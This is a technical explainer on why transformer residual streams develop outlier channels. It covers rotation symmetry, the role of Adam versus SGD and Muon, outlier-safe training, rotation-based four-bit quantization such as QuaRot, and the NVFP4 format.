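The main outlier channel in the 13-billion-parameter model had a median value of −58. BF16 numbers of that size are 0.25 apart, so if a layer adds 0.1 to the channel, the result rounds back to the original value. In a channel with a value near 1, where the gap is 0.0078, the same addition is kept with little error. Training should therefore move weak features out of channels that hold strong ones. In FP32 the gap at 58 is only about 0.000004, so this effect should be far weaker.

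The conjecture also requires rounding to do harm when features are instead spread over many channels. Suppose a feature of strength 58 points in a random direction in a stream of 1,280 channels, so that each channel receives about 1.6. A weak feature of strength 0.1, spread in the same way, adds about 0.003 to each channel, less than half the gap between representable values. The weak feature can still be recovered, because rounding errors differ from channel to channel and mostly cancel when a matrix reads the feature by summing over all 1,280 channels. If the errors are independent, the matrix recovers the 0.1 with a typical error of about 0.002. Rounding therefore hardly harms the weak feature when both features are spread over the whole stream, although it destroys a weak feature that shares a single channel with an outlier. This is a reason to doubt the conjecture even before any experiment.

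### The rotation symmetry

To test whether the axes matter, researchers can rotate them. Let x be the residual vector at one token. A layer normalizes it, reads it with a matrix W_in, applies some function f, and writes back with W_out:

x_new = x + W_out f(W_in N(x))

Now choose any rotation R, a matrix with RᵀR = I. Replace x with Rx, W_in with W_in Rᵀ, and W_out with R W_out. If the normalization satisfies N(Rx) = R N(x), the layer computes

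Rx + R W_out f(W_in RᵀR N(x)) = R(x + W_out f(W_in N(x))) = R x_new

The rotation cancels before f acts, so the neurons receive exactly the same inputs as before. The same holds for attention, which also reads and writes through matrices. If one also rotates the initial token vectors and counter-rotates the final matrix, which turns the stream into a score for each vocabulary item, the model's outputs stay identical for every text.

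The condition on N holds for a version of RMSNorm with a single learned multiplier α:

N(x) = αx / RMS(x), where RMS(x) is the square root of the average xᵢ²

A rotation doesn't change the length of x, so it doesn't change RMS(x) either. Standard LayerNorm breaks the condition by subtracting the average over channels, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and by giving each channel its own multiplier.

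In exact arithmetic, a transformer with the simpler normalization has no best set of axes. Its usual starting weights don't create one either, because independent Gaussian weights have the same distribution in every rotated basis. If training still produces special channels, the cause must be rounding or the training procedure.

### Rotating a 200-million-parameter model

Elhage and colleagues examined these possibilities in the 2023 paper that proposed kurtosis as a measure. Their model had 20 to 60 outlier channels in a typical layer, and its kurtosis was far above 3. When they randomly rotated the recorded activations, the kurtosis fell almost exactly to 3, which confirmed that the large values depended on the choice of axes.

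They then replaced LayerNorm with the single-multiplier version. The model performed just as well, and its activations were, if anything, slightly more heavy-tailed. Outliers therefore do not require LayerNorm's per-channel parts. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) removed all learned parameters from the normalization. This version produced the highest kurtosis of the normalizations they compared.

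The new normalization let Elhage and colleagues rotate the trained model itself. They multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a random rotation or its inverse, as in the derivation above, and measured the loss again. In exact arithmetic, the loss would have stayed at about 3.02. With rounding, it rose slightly on average, but by far less than it varies between models with different random seeds. The trained model evidently doesn't need to keep its large values in single channels to preserve precision.

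Rounding might still matter during training, when gradients also span many orders of magnitude. To check, the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the shared-rotation model, every layer applies the same rotation when it reads from the stream and the inverse when it writes, so the model stores and sums the stream in one set of axes while the weights act in another. In the independent-rotations model, every read and every write has its own rotation.

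| Model | Tails in the axes where the stream is stored | Tails in the axes where the weights act |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Heavy | Heavy (same axes) |
| Shared rotation | Kurtosis about 3 | About as heavy as in the standard model |
| Independent rotations | Kurtosis about 3 | Slight, mostly in early layers |

Both models trained as well as the original, so transformers don't need a common set of special axes to learn. If the conjecture were right, large values would have their own channels in the stored stream, where the model adds numbers of different sizes together. In the shared-rotation model, they instead disappeared from the stream and reappeared in the axes of the weights, which suggests that something acting on individual weights produces them. The independent-rotations model suggests that the effect builds up when many layers share the same axes.

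A small loophole remains because a layer also rounds its inputs and gradients in the axes of the weights. Elhage and colleagues called their case strong but "not completely airtight".

Later evidence from 16-bit training supports them. The single-author study *Off-Axis, On Purpose* inserted one fixed rotation partway through a 125-million-parameter model trained in BF16. Across 25 runs with 13 different rotations, the models reached the same quality. A training penalty favouring a random basis chosen in advance also produced middle layers organised around that basis, with no loss of quality. The averages exclude runs that failed to converge, including four of nine ordinary runs at this scale.

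### Why Adam depends on the axes

After ruling out normalization and, less firmly, rounding, Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam was the cause. The difference between Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older, simpler algorithm, follows from the same algebra.

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W_in. In the rotated model, the corresponding matrix W_in Rᵀ has gradient G Rᵀ. SGD subtracts the gradient times a learning rate η:

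W_in Rᵀ − η G Rᵀ = (W_in − ηG) Rᵀ

The result is a rotated copy of the updated original model. Since this is true at every step, the rotated model remains a rotated copy of the original throughout SGD training. Momentum, which replaces the gradient with a running average of past gradients, doesn't change this, because rotating an average gives the average of the rotated terms. SGD therefore does not favor any channel over a random direction.

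Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its gradient and v for the square of its gradient, and changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant. (The full version also corrects both averages for their start at zero.) On the first step, this amounts to dividing each gradient by its own magnitude, so every weight moves by about η whether its gradient is large or small.

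Suppose two weights have the gradient (1, 0.01). SGD moves them in proportion to the gradient, almost entirely along the first axis. Adam moves both by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient has coordinates (0.714, −0.700) and Adam's step becomes (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes. Adam's two steps are 45 degrees apart, although only the choice of axes changed.

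*Sliding Networks* (2026), a paper on residual architectures, works out how soon this shows. Its example is a very wide network whose output is the average of products aᵢwᵢ, where wᵢ is the value of channel i and all the numbers start out as independent Gaussians. After one step of Adam, the channel's value is

wᵢ + η aᵢ / (|aᵢ| + e)

where e is a small constant derived from ε. If e is negligible, each channel has moved up or down by exactly η, and the values no longer follow a Gaussian. SGD would instead have added a multiple of aᵢ, and a sum of two independent Gaussians is again Gaussian.

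A single Adam step breaks the symmetry but doesn't create outliers. With e at zero, the excess kurtosis after the step is −2η⁴/(1 + η²)², which is negative, so the tails are lighter than before. The algebra shows that Adam can treat channels differently from other directions, but not how repeated steps concentrate large values in a few channels.

### Replacing Adam with SGD

The most direct test is to change only the optimizer. A 12-million-parameter transformer trained with Adam on simple children's stories reaches an excess kurtosis above 100. The same model trained with SGD and momentum stays near 0 throughout, though it needs about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This largely rules out the possibility that the rotation experiments left open, because both models round their numbers and only one has outliers.

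In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison with a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They used the single-multiplier normalization and a modified softmax that lets attention weights sum to less than one, so a head can attend to nothing. They report ordinary kurtosis, not excess kurtosis.

| Optimizer | Scales each weight separately | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
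|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Yes | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | Yes | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | No | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | No | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Yes, in rotated axes | 3.0 | 26.8 |

RMSProp scales weights as Adam does but has no momentum, and it still produces a high kurtosis, so the scaling is a more likely cause than momentum. The two SGD models were trained eight times as long as the others, so their perplexities are hard to compare with those of the other models.

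OrthoAdam, the researchers' own algorithm, avoids that problem. It applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, computes Adam's averages and scaling in the rotated axes, and rotates the resulting step back. Training keeps Adam's speed, but the scaling is no longer aligned with the channels, and the outliers disappear with almost no increase in perplexity. Kaul and colleagues also noticed that in models with outliers, the largest weights are attached to the outlier channels, as one would expect if Adam had given those weights unusually large updates.

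Direct comparisons with SGD stop at 130 million parameters, since SGD is too slow for large transformers. OrthoAdam extends the evidence somewhat. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced kurtosis on tokens after the first from 352 to 3.0. He and colleagues, who trained models of up to 7 billion parameters, likewise identified large per-weight learning rates as important for outliers, and found fewer outliers with optimizers that rescale whole matrices. (Muon, now a popular alternative to Adam, belongs to this group.)

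### What Adam does not explain

Kaul and colleagues also found that kurtosis rose from 3.0 to 381 when they kept OrthoAdam but restored RMSNorm's per-channel multipliers. It was 188 with LayerNorm and 323 with ordinary softmax. Per-channel multipliers are therefore not necessary for outliers, as Elhage and colleagues had found, but they seem to be sufficient even when Adam's scaling no longer follows the channels.

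The softmax result makes more sense when the first token is separated from the rest. The next table gives the kurtosis of 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models from a longer set of training runs, all of which use the single-multiplier normalization.

| Training | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary softmax | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| Adam, modified softmax | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 446.4 | 20.2 |
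| OrthoAdam, modified softmax | 10.1 | 7.3 |

OrthoAdam mostly removes the outliers on ordinary tokens and leaves the first token nearly as extreme as before. The modified softmax does roughly the reverse. This matches the distinction between outlier channels, for which Adam's scaling seems mainly responsible, and massive activations, which depend on attention heads having to put surplus attention somewhere. The split is less clear in a LLaMA-style model of the same size, where OrthoAdam had no effect until the researchers also changed the softmax.

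Softmax never acts on individual channels, so something else, still unidentified, must have determined which channel carries the spike in the OrthoAdam models with ordinary softmax.

Residual connections, which carry x unchanged past each layer, also contribute. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, compared 24-layer transformers with and without them. Without the connection, each channel of a layer's output is a weighted sum of many values. If no term dominates, the sum is close to Gaussian, and under idealised assumptions excess kurtosis shrinks by a factor of about d, the number of channels. With the connection, the layer adds this sum to the channel's old value, so a value that was already large stays large.

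Excess kurtosis grew quickly in the residual model trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. It grew much less when the residual model was trained with KL Shampoo, which rescales gradients with whole matrices, but still ended high. In the residual-free model trained with KL Shampoo, it stayed near 0 throughout and was 0.26 at layer 16 after 50,000 steps. However, this model was less accurate, averaging 43.5% on eight reasoning tests, compared with 45.2% for the residual model with the same optimizer.

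Residual connections don't determine which channels hold outliers. Adding x to a layer's output is compatible with any rotation, as the derivation showed, and the small SGD-trained models had residual connections but no outliers. The connections preserve large values that something else has placed on an axis. In the models trained with KL Shampoo, per-channel multipliers in the normalization may have placed them there, though Ji and colleagues did not isolate the multipliers' effect. Their analysis predicts that removing the connections produces near-Gaussian activations only if the network also starts from orthogonal weight matrices and trains with a matrix-based optimizer.

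### Do the axes carry meaning?

Even if Adam were the only cause of outliers, that would not show whether Adam also aligns readable features with channels. Kurtosis can't measure that alignment.

de Varda and colleagues tested meaning directly in 12 language models. They repeated their comparison of original and randomly rotated axes, this time matching channels to properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical and not to another model's channels. The original axes did better on average for all five kinds of property, by 0.018 for grammaticality and by up to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly a word evokes the senses. In every model, however, an optimised rotation did better still.

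Most of this alignment develops during training. The researchers compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in random seed and measured how much better the original axes matched than rotated ones. At the start, the advantage was 0.003, indistinguishable from zero. By step 143,000 it had reached 0.014, and the largest increase came after step 30,000.

They suggest a mechanism involving Adam. Feed-forward neurons have a privileged basis, and Adam separately scales the update to each weight connecting a neuron to a residual channel. If a channel receives most of its input from a few neurons, it may become selective for the same inputs as those neurons. They did not test this, and none of the models they studied has a matched version trained with SGD.

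Outlier channels may also account for part of the gap. De Varda and colleagues excluded the first token and final punctuation because the huge vectors there had inflated their results. Persistent outlier channels could have a similar but milder effect, since a random rotation mixes them into every axis and so obscures weaker signals. Even if outliers explain none of the gap, the differences are too small to make a typical channel readable.

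### Directions privileged by content

Some directions in the residual stream are special because of how the model uses them, regardless of where the axes lie. The clearest examples come from the unembedding matrix, which contains one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The model's score for a token is the dot product of that token's direction and the final residual vector.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) uses the direction of the token that a model currently predicts as a reference. Guda removes this component from the residual stream and groups the remaining directions by how much they vary between prompts. In 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, the reference direction and the most variable group together had fewer than 20 effective dimensions on prompts with one-word answers, and wider models did not use more. Disturbing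 the most variable group changed the output immediately, while disturbing the next group changed it several tokens later. Part of this is expected, because disturbing the directions that vary most should have the largest effect. Guda also reports that the reference direction is nearly perpendicular to the main directions of variation, but this is true of most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

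*Off-Axis, On Purpose* reports a better-controlled test. In its trained models, the vectors that attention moves between tokens lie nearly perpendicular to the output directions. Turning these vectors 10 degrees towards the output directions raised the loss 64 times as much as turning them 10 degrees in a random direction. The ratio fell to 1.05 when each token kept its own turned vector and attention did not mix them, so the harm comes from blending one token's prediction into another's.

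Guda cites a 2026 Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, that finds readable directions in earlier layers too. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the residual stream at each layer alters the final residual stream, at the same token and at later ones, and averages these effects over 1,000 prompts. Combining the average with the unembedding matrix gives one direction per vocabulary item. A change along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the item, now or later. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens picked out "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

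The paper calls these directions "mechanistically privileged" because they interact with more of the model's weights than other directions do. They are readable because each is associated with a word, but they can't all be axis-aligned because there are more vocabulary items than channels. Rotating the model would rotate these directions too, without changing their meaning.

### When rounding acts as an activation function

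The evidence against the rounding conjecture comes from 16- and 32-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors are small relative to typical values. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a contrived case in which the errors are not small and rounding does make the axes special.

A linear network is a stack of matrices with no activation function between them. In exact arithmetic the stack is equivalent to a single matrix, so extra layers add nothing. Computers depart from exact arithmetic most sharply near zero. The smallest positive normal FP32 number, min, is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. The next number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹ larger, so the gap between zero and min is 2²³ (about 8 million) times as wide as the gap between min and the next number. (OpenAI's post gives 2²⁰, which doesn't fit the 23 fraction bits it lists for the format.) Some hardware fills the gap below min with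 extra values, but for most operations the software in the experiment disabled them and replaced any result smaller than min in magnitude with zero.

Even addition then depends on the order of the terms. For example, 2.5 min, −1.6 min and 1 min sum to exactly 1.9 min. Adding the first two gives 0.9 min, which becomes zero, so the total is 1 min. Adding the last two first gives −0.6 min, which also becomes zero, so the total is 2.5 min.

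OpenAI used this effect in a linear network that classifies handwritten digits and has two hidden layers of 512 units. The code divides the values in the hidden layers by 2¹²⁵ and scales the final output back up. A value that would have been smaller than 0.5 in magnitude then falls below 2⁻¹²⁶ and becomes zero, so rounding works as an activation function with a threshold of 0.5. Because it applies to each hidden unit separately, it singles out the units' axes just as ReLU does.

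Standard training can't exploit rounding, because backpropagation calculates gradients as if the arithmetic were exact. A network trained this way reached 94% accuracy on the training images and 92% on new ones. OpenAI then used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that improve the result. Because this method measures the network's output directly, it takes the effects of rounding into account. Accuracy rose to over 99% on the training images and 96.7% on new ones.

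OpenAI measured only accuracy, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the hidden units became readable. It does show that rounding can give a network a privileged basis if the rounding threshold is close to the size of typical values and the training method responds to the rounding. In 16-bit training, typical values are far above the underflow threshold. In four-bit formats the two are much closer, because FP4 rounds every scaled value below 0.25 in magnitude to zero and its largest value is only 6.

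## Training models without outlier channels

The largest value in symmetric INT4 is 7 steps, so with an outlier of 60, each step is 8.6 wide and every value below 4.3 in magnitude rounds to zero. In the 13-billion-parameter model from 2022, ordinary channels usually stayed between −3.5 and 3.5, so almost every value outside the outlier channels would become zero. Engineers want to run models at four bits because the weights then need only a quarter of the memory they do at 16 bits. To make this work, they can train a model in which no outlier channels form, or rotate a finished model so that the large values spread over all channels. Both approaches remove the outlier channels from the residual stream, but they affect interpretation of the model differently.

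### The Outlier Protected block

He et al. designed the Outlier Protected block, a transformer block with no normalization before its layers. To keep training stable without that normalization, the block multiplies each layer's output by a factor below 1, on the order of one over the square root of the depth, before adding it to the residual stream. It also normalizes queries and keys, which stops attention from collapsing onto single tokens. At 1.2 billion parameters, models with the new block and the standard block both reached a perplexity of 13.9.

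These models trained with AdamW, yet their kurtosis was up to four orders of magnitude lower than in standard models and never rose much above 20. (He and colleagues compute kurtosis from each channel's root-mean-square over many tokens, so the minimum is 1, when all channels are equally large.)

Their analysis helps explain how a change of architecture can suppress outliers even under Adam. If all token vectors have the same length and d channels, it implies

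kurtosis + C = d × (average squared cosine similarity between tokens)

where C is never negative and grows with the correlations between different channels. The right side is d if all token vectors point the same way, and about 1 if a large number of them point in random directions. Rotating the stream preserves the angles between tokens, so it leaves the right side alone and only shifts the total between kurtosis and C. The similarity between tokens therefore caps the kurtosis in any set of axes. An architecture that keeps token vectors distinct lowers the cap, while an optimizer can affect how much of the total lands on single channels.

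He and colleagues obtained their best results by also replacing Adam with SOAP, a newer optimizer. In their 125-million-parameter models, rounding weights and activations to INT8 raised perplexity from 16.00 to 63.4 for the standard block with Adam, and from 14.71 to 14.87 for the Outlier Protected block with SOAP.

### Muon and SOAP

Adam treats a weight matrix as a list of separate numbers. SOAP and Muon use the matrix's structure, so their updates depend far less on the choice of axes.

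Suppose a small weight matrix has a gradient with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Adam's first step has rows proportional to (1, 1) and (1, 1). If the input axes were rotated by 45 degrees, the step, written in the original axes, would have rows proportional to (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41).

Muon starts from the singular value decomposition of the gradient,

G = UΣVᵀ

where the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors and Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly the gradient acts along each pair of directions. Muon sets all the nonzero singular values to 1 and uses UVᵀ as its step. In the example, the singular values are 3 and 1, and the step has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the input axes by R turns the gradient into GRᵀ = UΣ(RV)ᵀ, so the step becomes

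U(RV)ᵀ = (UVᵀ)Rᵀ

This is a rotated copy of the original step, so Muon shares the property that keeps SGD from favouring any channel. In practice, Muon uses a running average of gradients and approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, but neither affects the argument.

SOAP rotates the gradient into axes derived from past gradients, applies Adam's scaling there, and rotates the result back. In the example, these axes lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the gradient is diagonal in them, with entries 3 and 1. SOAP's first step is the same as Muon's. *ARO* (2026) derives simplified versions of SOAP and Muon by rotating, applying a simple rule and rotating back. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) shows that SOAP and its relative Shampoo can also produce updates that rotate with the data.

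### Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, looked for a training method efficient enough to use at full scale. On their hardware, Shampoo ran at 75.5% of Adam's speed and needed about three times the memory. Muon ran at 97.9% of Adam's speed with a third less memory, so they chose Muon and made two changes to the architecture.

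The first is a normalization with one learned multiplier for all channels, like the one that let Elhage and colleagues rotate their model exactly. Park and colleagues also tried a fixed scale in place of the learned multiplier, but it either slowed early training or made later training unstable.

The second change concerns the embedding table, which supplies each token's initial vector. Using Muon on the embedding layers would have slowed training by another 6%, and earlier work had found that models converge better when Adam trains these layers. But Adam can create outlier channels in the table, which then carry over into the residual stream. Park and colleagues therefore placed a learned square matrix after the embedding table, and another before the unembedding, to mix the channels. Both start as orthogonal matrices. After training, engineers can multiply them into the embedding and unembedding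 tables, which leaves a model of the usual design. As in the shared-rotation experiment, the optimizer's axes differ from the residual stream's axes.

Park and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model this way on one trillion tokens, and a second model with Adam and the standard architecture. Kurtosis in the outlier-safe model stayed low throughout training. With weights and activations rounded to four bits, the outlier-safe model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for the Adam model. Twelve open models of similar size scored between 26.2 and 29.3. Many of the questions are multiple choice, so scores in the mid-twenties are close to what guessing would produce.

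Rounding lowered the Adam model's overall score by 19.4 points and the outlier-safe model's by 8.7. At 16 bits the Adam model scored higher, with 45.9 against the outlier-safe model's 44.4. The largest difference was on grade-school mathematics, where the Adam model scored 14.5 and the outlier-safe model 10.5. There was only one long run of each kind, so the gap at 16 bits could partly reflect chance or tuning.

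### Separating the optimizer from the architecture

The abstract also gives an excess kurtosis of 0.04 for outlier-safe models and 1,818.56 for standard ones. These figures come from shorter runs on 100 billion tokens, in which Park and colleagues added the changes separately.

| Optimizer | Single-scale norm | Embedding projection | Excess kurtosis | 16-bit average | 4-bit average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
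| Adam | No | No | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | No | No | 1,575.12 | 41.5 | 29.0 |
| Muon for all layers | No | No | 361.35 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | No | Yes | 703.23 | 40.0 | 30.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Yes | No | 66.69 | 41.8 | 36.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Yes | Yes | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.5 |

Muon hardly reduced kurtosis while Adam trained the embeddings and the normalization kept its per-channel multipliers. Using Muon everywhere reduced kurtosis by about 80%. The single-scale normalization had the largest individual effect, but kurtosis came close to zero only with all three changes. Park and colleagues conclude that outliers spread through the network once they form anywhere in it.

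No run combined Adam with both architecture changes, so we can't tell from the table how much of the final result is due to Muon. Xu (2026) likewise warns in *Survey of Optimizers* that the optimizer's contribution still has to be separated from the rest. Kaul and colleagues' smaller models offer a partial comparison. Adam still produced outliers in those models despite a single-multiplier normalization and a modified softmax, so architecture changes of this kind are evidently not always enough, though the models had no embedding projection.

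Kurtosis is also a poor guide to four-bit accuracy. The model trained with Muon in all layers had a fifth of the Adam model's kurtosis but a slightly lower four-bit score, and its four-bit perplexity was ten times as high.

The outlier-safe model still has attention sinks. In the Adam model's sink heads, the large query and key values are concentrated in a few channels, and most tokens get strongly negative attention scores. In the outlier-safe model, the large values are spread over many channels, and the scores for sinks and other tokens are more balanced. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so both arrangements let a head attend to almost nothing useful. Sinks can therefore form without outlier channels, which is consistent with the later finding by Sun, Canziani and colleagues that they can form without spikes.

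### Muon without the other changes

Training with Muon alone can make a model perform much worse at four bits. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with different optimizers, stopped each at the same loss, and rounded the weights and inputs of all linear layers to four bits. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks.

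| Optimizer | 350M | 760M | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 49.23 | 59.22 | 62.51 |
| Muon | 47.42 | 50.00 | 47.75 |
| Shampoo | 53.93 | 59.26 | 63.88 |
| SOAP | 49.08 | 46.22 | – |

Models trained with Muon had the smallest outliers, measured by the ratio of the largest value in a vector to the median one. Models trained with Shampoo had the largest outliers and the best accuracy. Neither this ratio nor kurtosis predicted which models would stay accurate after rounding.

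To find out why, Vlassis and colleagues split the error at each layer into the part inherited from earlier layers and the part added by the layer's own rounding. The inherited part was nearly always much larger, so the total error depends mostly on how strongly each layer amplifies existing errors. Outliers mainly affect the newly added part. Linear layers trained with Muon amplified errors the most, and those trained with AdamW and Shampoo the least. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that Muon's updates push equally in all directions. A matrix that amplifies all directions about equally passes on rounding noise as readily as signal, whereas one with a few dominant directions can amplify the signal while most of the noise fades.

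This is compatible with the outlier-safe results for Muon, where Park and colleagues also got poor four-bit scores without the architecture changes. The Adam results are harder to reconcile, because Vlassis and colleagues' AdamW models kept most of their accuracy while Park and colleagues' Adam model fell almost to chance. Training length and learning rate may both contribute to the difference. Park and colleagues trained on at least three times as many tokens and used a learning rate of 0.005 for Adam. Vlassis and colleagues found that higher learning rates produced larger outliers with every optimizer.

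The differences nearly vanished when Vlassis and colleagues applied four-bit rounding during training. The 1.5-billion-parameter models then scored 66.8 with AdamW, 67.1 with Muon and 67.3 with Shampoo.

Results from 2026 leave the question open. Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026), in *Advancing Model Refinement*, reported that fine-tuning with Muon also makes models more robust to four-bit rounding. They later discovered that their software had used AdamW in both groups, and they told readers not to rely on the finding. Ji and colleagues trained a transformer with residual connections using a matrix-based optimizer, and it still ended with high kurtosis. Matrix-based updates remove one cause of a network favouring its axes, but they don't guarantee a model without outliers or one that tolerates rounding.

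### Rotating a finished model

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses the rotation symmetry of the residual stream instead of changing how the model is trained. Suppose a stream has 4,096 channels, one with the value 60 and the rest with typical magnitudes around 1. A Hadamard matrix is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, whose entries all have the same magnitude, here 1/64. Applying it turns the 60 into a contribution of about 0.94 to every channel, with varying signs, and mixes the other values across the channels. The largest magnitude in the rotated vector is typically around 4.5, so the INT4 step shrinks from 8.6 to about 0.64.

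Whether this costs anything when the model runs depends on what lies between one matrix and the next:

- **Residual stream.** Engineers first multiply the normalization's per-channel multipliers into the matrices that follow. They can then fold the rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, as in the rotation experiments. The finished model does no extra work.
- **Attention values.** A head takes a weighted sum of value vectors over tokens and multiplies it by an output matrix. A rotation passes through a weighted sum unchanged, so it too can be folded into the matrices on either side.
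- **Queries and keys.** Most current models turn these vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position, after the matrices have produced them. A general rotation doesn't commute with this step. The model has to rotate both vectors afterwards, at run time, which leaves their dot product unchanged.
- **Neurons.** The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating its inputs would change the result. Only its outputs can be rotated.

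For the neurons' outputs a and a Hadamard matrix H, the layer computes

W_out a = (W_out Hᵀ)(Ha)

Engineers can calculate W_out Hᵀ in advance, but the model must compute Ha for every token. If H is a Hadamard matrix, this takes little compute because multiplying by H requires only additions, subtractions and one overall scaling. For 8,192 neurons, a fast algorithm needs about 106,000 additions and subtractions, whereas an arbitrary rotation would need 67 million multiplications.

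With its weights, activations and stored keys and values all at four bits, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 kept 99% of its zero-shot accuracy, and its perplexity rose by at most 0.47. At six and eight bits, LLaMA-2 models lost nothing even with plain rounding. Among later methods, SpinQuant learns the rotation, and KurTail optimizes it to reduce the kurtosis of the activations.

Park and colleagues applied several such methods to an Adam-trained model and an outlier-safe one, and measured each model's perplexity at four bits. GPTQ, listed in the table, chooses rounded weights so that their errors partly cancel.

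| Method | Adam | Outlier-safe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 14,475.51 | 45.92 |
| Hadamard transform on neurons | 4,794.00 | 19.27 |
| GPTQ added | 3,723.46 | 14.29 |
| QuaRot | 16.62 | 14.38 |
| SpinQuant | 14.94 | 13.66 |

Rotating the residual stream closed most of the gap between the two models, though the outlier-safe model still led by 1.3 points with SpinQuant. Transforming the neurons' outputs also more than halved the outlier-safe model's perplexity, which suggests that values remain uneven across its neurons even though its residual stream has no outlier channels.

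*OffQ* (2026) reports that activations still vary too widely after rotation for reliable four-bit inference. It uses a Hadamard rotation to turn an outlier into a constant offset shared by a group of channels. The zero-point, a constant that integer formats can include to shift the whole grid, absorbs this offset.

### Reading a rotated model

A rotation moves every feature direction in the residual stream but loses none of them. If a feature had direction d in the original stream, it has direction Rd in the rotated one, and its strength is the same because

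(Rd) · (Rx) = d · x

A researcher with a sparse autoencoder for the original model can apply the same rotation, R, to the autoencoder's input weights, dictionary directions and offset. The same features then activate on the same texts, apart from rounding error. Even if the engineers don't publish R, anyone with both versions of the weights can recover it by comparing the embedding tables. A researcher with only the rotated model can train a new autoencoder, since this doesn't require special axes.

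A Hadamard rotation removes whatever meaning single channels had. In LLaMA-2 7B before rotation, a value of about 2,600 in channel 1415 marks the first token or the first full stop or line break. The rotation spreads this value out, adding or subtracting about 41 in each of the 4,096 channels, where it mixes with contributions from all the others. The signal can still be read along the direction that used to be channel 1415, but no single channel isolates it.

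Neurons keep their axes and respond to the same texts after the residual stream is rotated, because the rotation cancels before the activation function. For example, a neuron that responded to both Korean text and academic citations still responds to both. The extra Hadamard transform comes after the activation function, so a researcher can record the neurons' outputs before the model applies it.

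Multiplying by Rᵀ recovers the original axes of an ordinary model that engineers have rotated. An outlier-safe model never forms outlier channels, so there is no known rotation to undo. The loss for interpretability is probably small, since de Varda and colleagues found that ordinary channels track linguistic properties only slightly better than random directions do. If Adam causes that small advantage, as they suggest, it should shrink in models trained with Muon. The activation function still gives the neurons a privileged basis under any optimizer.

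### Adam and Muon features compared

No study appears to have directly compared how readable features are in models trained with Adam and with Muon. The closest is *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, by Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They trained image classifiers and GPT-2-style language models of 124 and 354 million parameters with different optimizers, then tested them on corrupted inputs and new tasks. The models trained with Muon did better on both.

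Ruan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on each layer's activations. The classifiers separated the correct answer from the alternatives by a wider margin at nearly every layer in the models trained with Muon. Those models' activations also had a higher effective rank, meaning that they spread more evenly over perpendicular directions.

Neither measure depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the activations leaves the effective rank unchanged, and a linear classifier rotated the same way keeps its margins. The results therefore don't show whether the features learned with Muon line up with channels or neurons, or whether people can name them. A higher effective rank could mean that features overlap less and are easier to separate, or that the model represents more of them.

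Park and colleagues have released their trained models, so researchers could train sparse autoencoders in the same way on the Adam and outlier-safe versions and ask people to label the features without knowing which model each came from. Labelling individual neurons under the same conditions would test whether removing outlier channels from the residual stream affects the neuron axes, which the activation function still privileges.

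## Training in four-bit floating point

Engineers remove outlier channels mainly so that a finished model can withstand four-bit rounding. Recent chips can also do much of the training arithmetic in four bits, so rounding can now affect a network while it learns. The rounding errors are large compared with typical activations, as they were in OpenAI's linear network, where rounding worked as an activation function. If number formats push features onto the axes or away from them, the effect should be easiest to see in four-bit training.

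### The NVFP4 format

NVFP4 stores each number on the FP4 grid, whose eight magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each block of 16 adjacent numbers has its own scale, and the whole matrix, or tensor, has another. NVIDIA sets out the procedure in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). The ideal scale for a block is

s = (largest magnitude in the block) / 6

which places the block's largest number exactly on 6. The chip has only eight bits for s, in the E4M3 format, whose values stop at 448. Before storing the block scales, it therefore multiplies them all by

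2,688 / (largest magnitude in the tensor)

where 2,688 is 6 × 448. The largest block scale then lands exactly on 448. A 32-bit tensor scale reverses this multiplication at the end. Counting the block scales, NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per number.

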